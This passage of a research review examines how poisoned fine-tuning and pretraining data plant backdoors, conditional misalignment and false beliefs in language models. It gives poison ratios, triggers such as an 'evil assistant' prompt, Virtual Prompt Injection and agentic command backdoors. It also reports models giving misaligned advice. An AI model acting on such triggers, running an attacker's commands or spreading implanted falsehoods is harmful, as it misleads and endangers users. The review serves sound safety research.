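Adding clean examples can't make up for having too few poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German at about 500 poisoned lists, but not at 400. This threshold also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights. When batches were so small that most contained no poisoned example, 500 poisoned lists were not enough.

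### A regression model of attribution

To explain these results, Clarke and colleagues propose a simple statistical model in which the trait can belong to the task, the trigger or partly to both. In the German experiment, the task is continuing a sequence of numbers and the trigger is the name Michael. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples. Let u be the part of it that the trained model attributes to the task, and v the part that it attributes to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training chooses u and v to minimise

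n_p(θ − u − v)² + q·n_c·u² + a·u² + c·v².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples. These contain both the task and the trigger, so u and v should add up to θ.
- n_c is the number of clean examples. These contain the task but not the trait, so any value of u other than zero is an error.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
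- a and c measure the resistance to changing the original model. They have the same effect as adding a clean examples that contain only the task and c clean examples that contain only the trigger.

The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c. A whole request and its format are a much stronger signal inside the network than a single name, so a smaller weight change can attach the trait to them. Under this assumption, the trait attaches to the task by default when there are no contrast examples.

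Setting the derivatives for u and v to zero gives the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger, L = v/θ:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The same equations give the task's share, u/θ = L·c/(a + q·n_c). Clarke and colleagues focus on L because their test prompts, such as a request for a short story, contain the trigger but not the task. For a poisoned topic, u matters just as much because it determines the response to a plain question on the topic. So u corresponds to override and v to the trigger effect.

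For an example, take the researchers' illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples. Then c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean examples, c/a is 30 and L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, the last term shrinks to about 0.015, and L rises to 1/1.315, or about 0.76. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Clean examples (n_c) | Similarity (q) | Share attributed to the task | Share attributed to the trigger (L) |
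|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

In this model, the poison strongly affects the task even without clean data, so test prompts that leave out the task don't reveal the effect. The digit experiment fits this pattern, because the network trained without contrast examples made few errors on other patched digits but misread most digits from 0 to 4.

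The 0.76 is close to the 72.0% of German answers, but this doesn't confirm the model, because L is a share of the trait, not of responses, and the researchers chose a and c for illustration. A better test is which poisoned share works best when the total number of examples is fixed. The formula puts it at about √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q is 1. The German rate peaked at 30% or 35%, depending on the set of runs, which would put q between about 0.2 and 0.3. That seems low for clean lists so similar to the poisoned ones. The formula therefore predicts the shape of the curve better than its details.

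Clarke and colleagues note that the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning (1972) makes a similar prediction. If two cues appear together before an outcome, a strong association between one cue and the outcome limits what the animal learns about the other cue. Presenting the stronger cue without the outcome weakens its association and lets the other cue's association grow stronger. Contrast examples do the same by presenting the task without the trait.

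### Backdoors without contrast examples

Contrast examples are not strictly necessary for a conditional behaviour. Gemma-3-4b-it began to answer Michael in German when the researchers trained it on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it did so every time. It never answered in German without the name. Qwen3-8B also learned a backdoor from 30,000 poisoned lists alone if the researchers added the name after the German-speaking model had written the lists. The formula does not predict these results. Without clean data, it limits L to a/(a + c), which is about 0.03 with the values above, however much poison the training set contains.

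Adding more poisoned and clean examples sometimes weakens the backdoor, even though it should strengthen it. In an experiment with number lists from a misaligned model, training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples produced a misalignment rate of 70%. With 150,000 of each, the rate was only 26%.

The formula also leaves out the training algorithm. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which adapts the size of the update for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't, Gemma-3-4b-it never learned to answer Michael in German. Qwen3-8B picked up a little of the 19th-century persona from the bird names, but showed it about equally often for Michael (8.8%) and for the control prompts (10.1%). Clarke and colleagues couldn't rule out that these models needed more training. Even so, predicting the outcome from the data alone would be unwise, and they describe their regression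 model as a simplified hypothesis.

A backdoor can also form without contrast examples if the trigger explains the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, without any clean data. When they trained it without a special prompt, 54.0% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, the rate was 53.4% when they tested the model with that prompt and 11.3% when they tested it without. An instruction to be evil is a much stronger signal than the name Michael, so the assumption that c is far larger than a may not hold here. The effect disappeared at a higher learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger.

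### Making a general behaviour conditional

With no trigger in the data, clean examples seemed simply to cancel the broad effect of the same financial advice. After training on 1,500 examples of the advice alone, between 19.0% and 25.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions with ordinary answers reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

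The result changed when the researchers marked the poisoned examples with a meaningless tag. They put "Deployment: mk-2f" in the system prompt of 6,000 poisoned examples and again added 30,000 general instructions without it. Between 38.7% and 43.5% of answers were misaligned with the tag, compared with at most 3.6% without it. The prompt about being evil worked the same way with 1,500 poisoned examples.

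General instructions were enough here, although they had failed to bring out the backdoor in the German experiment. The difference may be that the financial advice already affected answers to general questions, so the clean data only had to remove the misalignment from prompts without the trigger. But these were not questions about money in particular. The low rates therefore don't establish that the model would give sound financial advice without the tag. (A model that misbehaves only on prompts resembling its harmful training data shows what researchers call conditional misalignment.)

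An earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) made a persona conditional in a similar way. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the training data combined 3,000 benign examples that the model had answered itself with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. After this training, GPT-4.1 normally identified as ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for that format, it could take on the Hitler persona and give misaligned answers.

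Clarke and colleagues note, in discussing the work, that training on the 90 examples alone also produced the persona without the format. The benign examples therefore narrowed a behaviour that the poison could produce by itself. In the German experiment, by contrast, the model showed the behaviour only after the researchers added clean data. The attribution problem can explain both results, because whether the poison seems strong or harmless on its own depends partly on whether the test questions contain the feature that the model has linked to the behaviour.

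### Applying the mechanism to false facts

If a trainer fine-tunes a model on documents that give a false oven temperature of 450°F, with no trigger and no documents that give the correct temperature, the model would most naturally tie the false answer to the topic. The topic is a strong feature that all the false documents share, and it never appears in the training data without the false claim. This would explain why false documents usually produce a general belief. It is an inference, however, because Clarke and colleagues trained models on traits and a classifier on false labels, not on factual claims. The link to the topic is probably even stronger for a factual claim, because the claim is about the topic, whereas answering in German is unrelated to number sequences.

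Slocum and colleagues put a tag on their false documents but not on the web pages, so the tag perfectly predicted the falsehood. This comes close to testing whether such a predictor makes a model assert a false fact only when the predictor is present. The model asserted the false claim in answer to ordinary questions without the tag, whereas a simple view of backdoors predicts that it would do so only after the tag.

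The attribution account explains this well. Web pages on random subjects hardly ever give the correct oven temperature for a cake, so they provide almost no contrast within the topic. In the formula, q is close to zero, and nearly all of the false belief stays attached to the topic. The web pages are like the images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 in the digit experiment, which confined the error to the digits from 0 to 4 but didn't tie it to the patch.

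The tag did affect how often the model brought up the subject unprompted. One model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced such mentions, and adding the tag reduced them further. The researchers excluded the tag from the training loss, so the model learned to continue from it but not to produce it. They conclude that this taught the model to bring up the claim unprompted only after the tag, while leaving the belief largely intact.

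The web pages do provide contrast for this behaviour, because they are thousands of examples of text in which an ALS drug doesn't suddenly come up. One set of documents can therefore produce a general belief and a conditional habit of mentioning it. The separation is imperfect, since the final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text also affected how strongly models held the false beliefs.

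A more direct test would keep the tagged documents about 450°F ovens and replace the web pages with untagged documents that give 350°F. If attribution works for facts as it does for digits, the model should give the correct temperature when asked plainly and the false one after the tag. Varying the number of correct documents would show how many are needed to turn the belief into a backdoor. The work on false facts in the prompt used a related design, adding untagged instructions with the original model's answers to keep the model's behaviour unchanged when no fact was supplied.

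The mechanism could also make a false belief conditional by accident. If a training set contains false claims about baking in forum posts and correct ones in textbooks, the style of the text separates the two, just as a planted phrase would. A model could then learn to give a false oven temperature of 450°F in casual conversation and the correct 350°F in formal writing.

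## False beliefs that hold only in some contexts, and topics that act as triggers

Researchers have also deliberately tied errors to a trigger, such as a name. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions with two possible answers correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They wrote 12 sets of questions and gave Bob a consistent mistake in each. In one set, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In another, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight open models on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

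The same kinds of question appear in the training data with both names, and only the name shows which answer is wanted. Even with such close contrast examples, fine-tuning had trouble teaching Bob's mistakes about capital cities and about who wrote which books.

The models still represented the correct answers internally while giving Bob's wrong ones. Mallen and colleagues showed this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes to recognise correct answers in Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct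 answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best method was about three quarters of the way from the lower score to the higher.

These models are an imperfect example of conditional belief because several question sets ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere. An answer that is false about the city may still accurately report Bob's opinion, so a model could learn to give it without treating the claim as true in any context.

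### One model for any false claim

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* aims to avoid this kind of role-play with a single model that treats any claim in a tagged block of the prompt as something it already knows. Ordinary SDF needs a new round of training for each set of claims, which makes it inconvenient for studying how a model behaves under many different false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing it.

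Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, keeps the generated documents but puts the claim in front of them. Each training row starts with a tag that contains one short claim, and a document that treats the claim as true follows. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(x_t | claim, x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the document only. In ordinary SDF the claim is missing from the condition, so the model has to store the falsehood in its weights. Here the prompt supplies it, and a model can lower the loss on every document by learning one general rule, which is to write as though the tagged claim were true.

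The main model, a version of Qwen3-8B, was trained on 526,740 rows covering 1,025 facts. About 94% of the rows were documents, and the rest were conversations. Some documents had true facts in the tag to keep the model from learning that a tag signals a falsehood. The conversations included ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim, to teach the model to behave normally in all three cases.

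These conversations did a lot to keep the belief conditional. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the rate of false belief without any tag was 0.56, and it rose to 0.67 and 0.77 at higher learning rates. In the run they used to choose the learning rate, three learning rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps when the claim was in the tag, but only the lowest kept belief at the original model's level without the tag. Whether a belief stays conditional can therefore depend on a training setting unrelated to the content of the data.

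### How far the tagged belief goes

The researchers measured belief more strictly than the studies of ordinary SDF did. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. In one published example, the tag states that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the user asks how old the company is. In its reasoning, the model presents the founding date as something it remembers and assumes that the year is 2023. It answers 28.

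They trained a separate series of models on increasing numbers of facts, with 100 documents for each, and tested how well the rule carried over to claims that none of the models had seen. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about ten percentage points. Extra documents about the same facts had less effect. With 40 training facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

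Training raised the rate by 0.77, from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86. However, the same language model wrote both the training and test facts. On false claims from two public datasets, many of them quite implausible, the rate was only about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

The result was more worrying for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it agreed with the tagged claim about 90% of the time, but it agreed without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Most of its apparent belief came from following the tag. Counting only agreement with the claim would have made the training look successful.

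On questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates, the main prompt-conditioned model came close to 25 models that had each learned one claim through ordinary SDF. This held for most kinds of claim. It cited the prompt much more often in practical tasks. It also fell short of the other models on events after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

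The difference was clearest when the user challenged the claim. In the push-back test, the user asks whether the claim is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally insists that authoritative references state the opposite. The belief survives only if the model asserts the claim at first and after both objections. The prompt-conditioned model did better than the original model with the same prompt but worse than the SDF models, probably because each SDF model had trained on 10,000 documents with supporting detail about its claim. The prompt-conditioned model had only one sentence about the claim, and nothing in its training had weakened what it already knew on the subject.

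Further training rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This narrowed the gap under push-back but didn't close it. It may have taught the model not to mention the tag rather than to believe the claim, which is one reason the researchers also examined its activations.

One of their smaller experiments is also relevant to the earlier question of whether short question-and-answer pairs can implant a belief that a model will use. Adding more short pairs in which the answer followed the tagged claim did not raise the belief rate, and the effect didn't carry over to practical tasks. The researchers attributed this to the lack of reasoning in such pairs.

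### Conditions that remain after clean training

Adding harmless examples to the training data to remove a harmful behaviour can also make that behaviour conditional. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea. "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" produced no misaligned answers, while the same message about a fishing trip produced them 8.7% of the time. For a question about making quick money, the rate rose from zero to 4.3% when the user mentioned the maritime industry.

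They found a much larger effect with computer code. The harmful examples were programming answers with security flaws, and the harmless ones were ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples. With this prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. Models trained first on the harmful data and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt contained the same kind of cue.

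Models trained on more insecure code generally gave more misaligned answers under the coding prompt, but not to every question. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a single wish, for example, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate proportion of insecure code and then fell. Clarke and colleagues found a similar peak in their German experiment.

A false belief might behave in the same way. Suppose a model recommends baking cakes at 450°F, and a developer tries to correct this by training it on thousands of correct chatbot-style answers. If the false claim came from oven manuals, the model might then give the right temperature in conversation but the wrong one when asked to write a manual. A test with only chat questions would miss this.

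But Dubiński and colleagues measured harmful attitudes, not belief in a particular claim. They didn't report whether the model trained on fish recipes would call the poisonous ingredients safe. Their closest test of factual knowledge was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on which this model did as well as the original. They asked those questions without mentioning fish or the sea, so the result doesn't show how the model would answer with that cue present.

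Another of their datasets trained the model to tell obvious lies under a system prompt that asked for them. Afterwards, the model could give misaligned answers under that prompt and under harmless prompts with a similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. This is closer to training on false facts, but the outcome was again general misalignment. It does suggest that a model can learn a looser condition than the one in its training data, so testing only the exact wording may underestimate how often the behaviour will appear.

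### When the topic is the trigger

The recipe data contained no safe fish dishes, so the subject of fish did the work that a planted phrase does in an ordinary backdoor. An attack called Virtual Prompt Injection relies on this. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe an attacker who chooses a "trigger scenario", such as any discussion of Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as describing him negatively. The poisoned model should respond to a prompt x as follows:

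- if x fits the trigger scenario, M(x) is a response to x with the instruction added;
- otherwise, M(x) is a response to x alone.

The user never sees the instruction, and nobody has to insert it when the model is in use. The researchers had another model answer ordinary questions about the topic under the instruction, then paired the questions with those answers and left the instruction out. They poisoned Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, by including 520 of these examples in a training set of 52,000. They tested it on 200 new questions for each topic and had ChatGPT judge the tone of the answers.

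| Topic and intended tone | Original model | Poisoned model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 66.0 |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 10.5 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 37.5 |

The change is the override p − b, applied to tone instead of a false answer. One of the smaller changes has the highest rate in the table, 97%. Yan and colleagues suspect that the negative attack worked best on OpenAI because the pre-training data contained relatively little about the company, and worst on abortion because the data contained a lot about it. This resembles the pattern for false facts, where a model's existing knowledge affects how easily training can override it. However, the positive attack changed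 answers about abortion the most, so the amount of pre-training data can't be the whole explanation.

The poisoned models changed little on other topics. In a separate attack, the researchers made the model add a harmless line to Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems.

### Where a topic ends and a trigger begins

A poisoned model that "speaks falsely about cakes" could have either an implanted belief or a backdoor. If the ordinary questions are all questions on the topic, a successful attack implants a belief when the attacker's condition covers all of them and creates a backdoor when it covers only a subset. The backdoor's trigger is whatever feature sets that subset apart.

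Suppose an attacker wants the false oven temperature to reach only commercial bakeries. Out of 1,000 questions about baking cakes, 100 mention a commercial kitchen. The poisoned model answers 450°F to 95 of those and to 18 of the remaining 900. Over the whole topic, the false answer appears 11.3% of the time, which looks like a belief that barely took hold. Splitting the questions gives 95% with the commercial kitchen and 2% without it, which is a strong backdoor. (The numbers are invented.)

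The classification depends on what the model learned, which may differ from what the attacker intended. An attack meant to affect only answers to commercial bakeries could also affect answers to home bakers if the training data contained no correct answers for them. An attack meant to cover the whole topic could be narrower than planned if, for example, every poisoned example was a request for a recipe.

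Virtual Prompt Injection is harder to classify because a negative tone isn't a claim about anything in particular. A model can be negative about any politician, so Biden's name acts as a trigger among questions about politicians, but questions about Biden need no further trigger. A false claim about Biden doesn't have this ambiguity, since it could only be given in answer to questions about him. The Python attack is more clearly a backdoor because the added line has nothing to do with the task and could go into a program in almost any language.

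Yan and colleagues call their attack a backdoor but note that, strictly speaking, it is targeted poisoning, because the trigger is part of the core meaning of the user's request. Their results concern opinions more than facts. Some test questions were factual, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, and the researchers think the attack could hardly steer the answers to these without ruining them.

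Later work has mostly kept the word "backdoor". *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are particular tokens, from semantic triggers, which are meanings. Its main example of a semantic attack is Virtual Prompt Injection. In its syntactic attacks, the prompt has to be about the chosen topic and also contain the chosen tokens, so comparing the two kinds of attack is close to comparing a bias that covers a whole topic with a backdoor within that topic.

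In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that both kinds of attack could produce the intended bias, but that semantic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias. Perhaps a model can use a topic as a trigger more easily than a few arbitrary tokens. But the attacks also constructed their poisoned data differently, so the type of trigger may not explain the whole difference. Positive bias was difficult to produce with either kind of attack. The high starting rates in Yan and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason, which is that a model that already describes a subject positively can't become much more positive.

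Some recent attacks use trigger phrases that are more natural than an odd string but more specific than a whole topic. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate both the phrases and the poisoned examples. In one scenario, the words "fast food" lead the poisoned model to recommend a particular restaurant chain. After training on 200 poisoned examples, three open models did this on 94% to 96% of triggered prompts. In another scenario, the poisoned model confidently makes false statements whenever a certain term is present.

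To test whether such a model has learned the phrase or the subject, researchers can ask it for a quick, cheap burger without using the words "fast food". The success rate on triggered prompts can't distinguish the two cases. If the model still recommends the chain, the bias covers the topic however it is raised, and if it doesn't, the phrase is a trigger in the ordinary sense. The same test works for false statements if the subject can be described without the trigger term.

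### Backdoors taught as facts

A model can also learn the condition that triggers a false or harmful answer as though it were a fact. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned pretraining data taught models that a certain feature of the input calls for a certain computer command, which would let an attacker run a program on the user's machine.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. This took three more stages of training, all on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor therefore had to survive all three stages.

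The poison came in two forms. *Demonstrations* were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. *Declarations* were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the connection between the trigger and the command but didn't show an assistant acting on it. Hu and colleagues modelled the declarations on SDF. They tested each form with two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant, and the other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a user's computer.

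| Trigger, in the 4-billion-parameter model | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These figures are the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts (Pass@32). This measure is relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it is a poor guide to how often a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^32, so an s of about 8% on every prompt would give 92.7%. The true average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 8% to 92.7%, depending on how unevenly the successes are spread across prompts.

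The poisoning created a backdoor, judging by the models' behaviour. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of clean requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the researchers removed the rare string from the test tasks. Unpoisoned models never produced it, even with a trigger present. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poison, so the models had learned the general pattern and not a list of examples. Its success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest.

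Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the advantage of declarations. They suggest that demonstrations teach a *response pattern*, a way to reply to conversations of a certain kind, while declarations teach a *belief* about which command a situation calls for. Clean conversations later in training can overwrite the response pattern because they teach the agent how to reply in similar situations. They also show the agent how to use its tools, but they never contradict the false rule, so the agent can still apply that rule in a format that did not appear in the poisoned data.

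On this account, a model can have an implanted belief and a backdoor at the same time. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on documents claiming that cakes need 450°F in one brand of oven. If it accepts the claim, it will give the normal temperature to most users and the false one to anyone who mentions that brand. Its behaviour is conditional, but it treats the false rule behind that behaviour as true in general. If someone asks which ovens need a higher setting, it might name the brand, even though the question contains no trigger.

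The experiment doesn't establish that this is what happened, because the two kinds of poison differed in more than whether they stated or showed the rule. The declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and variety is known to help a model apply what it has learned in new contexts. The demonstrations were also deliberately written in conversation formats other than the one the finished agent would use. This was realistic, since an outside attacker wouldn't know that format, but it may have put the demonstrations at a disadvantage that prose documents don't share. A fairer test would match the two sets for variety and then ask the models about the rule in plain questions, without the trigger. Models with a false belief should be able to state the rule, unlike models that had learned only a response pattern.

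## Effects on questions outside the topic

Training on a falsehood can change a model's answers to questions that are outside the falsehood's topic and contain no trigger, although neither an implanted belief nor a backdoor should affect them. For example, a model that has learned a false claim about cakes might become more willing to accept that an imaginary mineral exists. For a set of questions outside the topic, p − b measures this spillover, just as it measures override within the topic.

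### Telling true statements from false ones

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post about a small set of experiments, looked inside the model for effects on other topics. Its author fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents. Each model learned one set of false claims: bad baking advice such as using frozen butter in cake batter, a claim that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, or a claim that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where you are.

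The author then used a linear probe to estimate how true other statements looked to each model. The probe computes

ŷ = σ(wᵀa), with w = μ_T − μ_F,

where a is the vector of activations at the model's middle layer, μ_T and μ_F are the average vectors for true and false statements in a separate dataset, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The test used 40 simple statements, for example that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the average probe score for the true and false statements and the gap between them.

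| Training data | 3B: true | 3B: false | 3B: gap | 8B: true | 8B: false | 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: baking | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: dwarf planet | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Control: travel bookings | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
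| Control: assistant conversations | – | – | – | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Control: maths problems | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap between scores for true and false statements narrowed in all six models trained on false claims, by an average of 0.08 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. Fitting a new probe after training didn't remove the effect. Scores for false statements rose in the smaller model, while scores for true statements fell in the larger one.

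The author attributes the change to the falsehoods, because two of the control datasets left the gap almost unchanged. But the maths problems, which contained no planted falsehoods, narrowed it by 0.13, more than the false baking documents did. A change of subject or style may therefore be enough to narrow the gap. The study didn't include synthetic documents about true facts, which would have been the closest comparison. A lower probe score also doesn't establish that the model would answer a question about Shakespeare wrongly.

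The same study tested statements that the false claim would make more likely. If astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, for instance, schools would probably have updated their science curricula. In the 3B model, the average score for such statements rose by 0.05 to 0.27 for all three topics, but scores for unrelated statements changed too. In the 8B model, scores for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but scores for related statements rose only for the mathematics claim.

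Scores for these neighbouring statements changed even where the prior belief was strong. Statements with the lowest scores before training tended to rise the most, and negated versions with high scores tended to fall the most. This is compatible with the finding that claims contrary to basic knowledge are hard to implant, because a statement's score can rise from 0.05 to 0.30 and still count as false. Noisy scores also tend to move towards the middle when remeasured, which could produce the same pattern, but the unrelated statements showed no such trend.

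### Bringing up the claim unprompted

Spillover is easier to see when a model mentions the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues asked the model trained on the false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio to help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The model invented a doctor who had lost her sister to ALS and who reviews the drug's supposedly impressive trial results.

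The training objective suggests why this happens. Without a tag, the model has to predict the opening of each document with no preceding context, and nearly every document soon turns to the same subject. The model can lower its loss by making that subject more likely everywhere. This bias raises the loss on the added web pages, and the masked tag lets the model limit the bias to tagged documents.

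When Slocum and colleagues kept the tag but removed the web pages, the model mentioned the claim more often. When they included the tag in the loss instead of masking it, belief in the claim weakened. Using 8,000 false documents instead of 40,000 also greatly reduced mentions of the claim, but weakened belief in it.

The researchers also told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and asked them to identify it. The models sometimes named the implanted claim, but did so about as often when told the information was true. They evidently named it because it was prominent, not because they recognised it as false. Adding web pages and a masked tag almost eliminated this behaviour.

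Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe the opposite problem. Their models at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, could recall implanted facts when asked but didn't use them in practical tasks. So they dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages as well. They also tried starting the training documents with the prompts from their tests, which worked best for some models but made others much worse at chatting. This method also ties the claim to those prompts, so a test that uses them could make a conditional belief look general.

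Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) had side effects unrelated to the false facts. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, between 2% and 10% of answers could trail off into random text or text resembling a training document. Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. Some models also did worse on general benchmarks after SDF. A wrong answer outside the topic may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from what the documents claimed.

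### Real and invented things

Another test, from Nutter and colleagues (2026), is meant to measure whether a model can tell real things from fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* applied it to Qwen3-8B and to 25 copies, each of which had learned one false fact through ordinary SDF. General damage to the copies doesn't explain the results, because their scores on three general benchmarks were within noise of the original's.

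For each entity e, the researchers asked whether it was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

They averaged this over several wordings and system prompts. Reality separation is the mean of p(e) over 24 real entities minus its mean over 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model doesn't separate the two groups. One set of fictional entities contained famous ones, such as Hogwarts. The other contained names the researchers had made up, such as the mineral orrenite, each paired with a real entity of the same type.

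| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented names | Mean p(e), invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary SDF on one fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

Ordinary SDF greatly weakened the model's ability to reject invented names, even though each copy had learned only one false fact. The mean p(e) for the real entities in that set rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963, so SDF didn't make the model doubt real things. A plausible reason is that training on thousands of confident documents about something untrue teaches a model to accept unfamiliar names. But this experiment, like the study of Llama models, didn't include a comparison with documents about true facts. The test also makes the model choose between two words without reasoning first, so it may exaggerate the mistakes a user would see.

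The prompt-conditioned model kept most of its ability, despite training on documents about 1,025 facts. This may be because the training affected only prompts that contain the tag, and the test prompts had no tag. But the model had also trained on ordinary instructions and some documents about true facts, and either could have helped preserve its ability.

### Wrong answers in one field

Narrow training on wrong answers can have a more serious effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets that were each based on 6,000 questions from one of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model was asked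 for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

The wrong answers had come from a model instructed to give them, so the training could have passed on that model's disposition along with its mistakes. The OpenAI team also tested reinforcement learning, by rewarding another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. That model, too, became misaligned in many of the fields, although its only feedback was a score.

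When the OpenAI team fine-tuned models on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect answers. Training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

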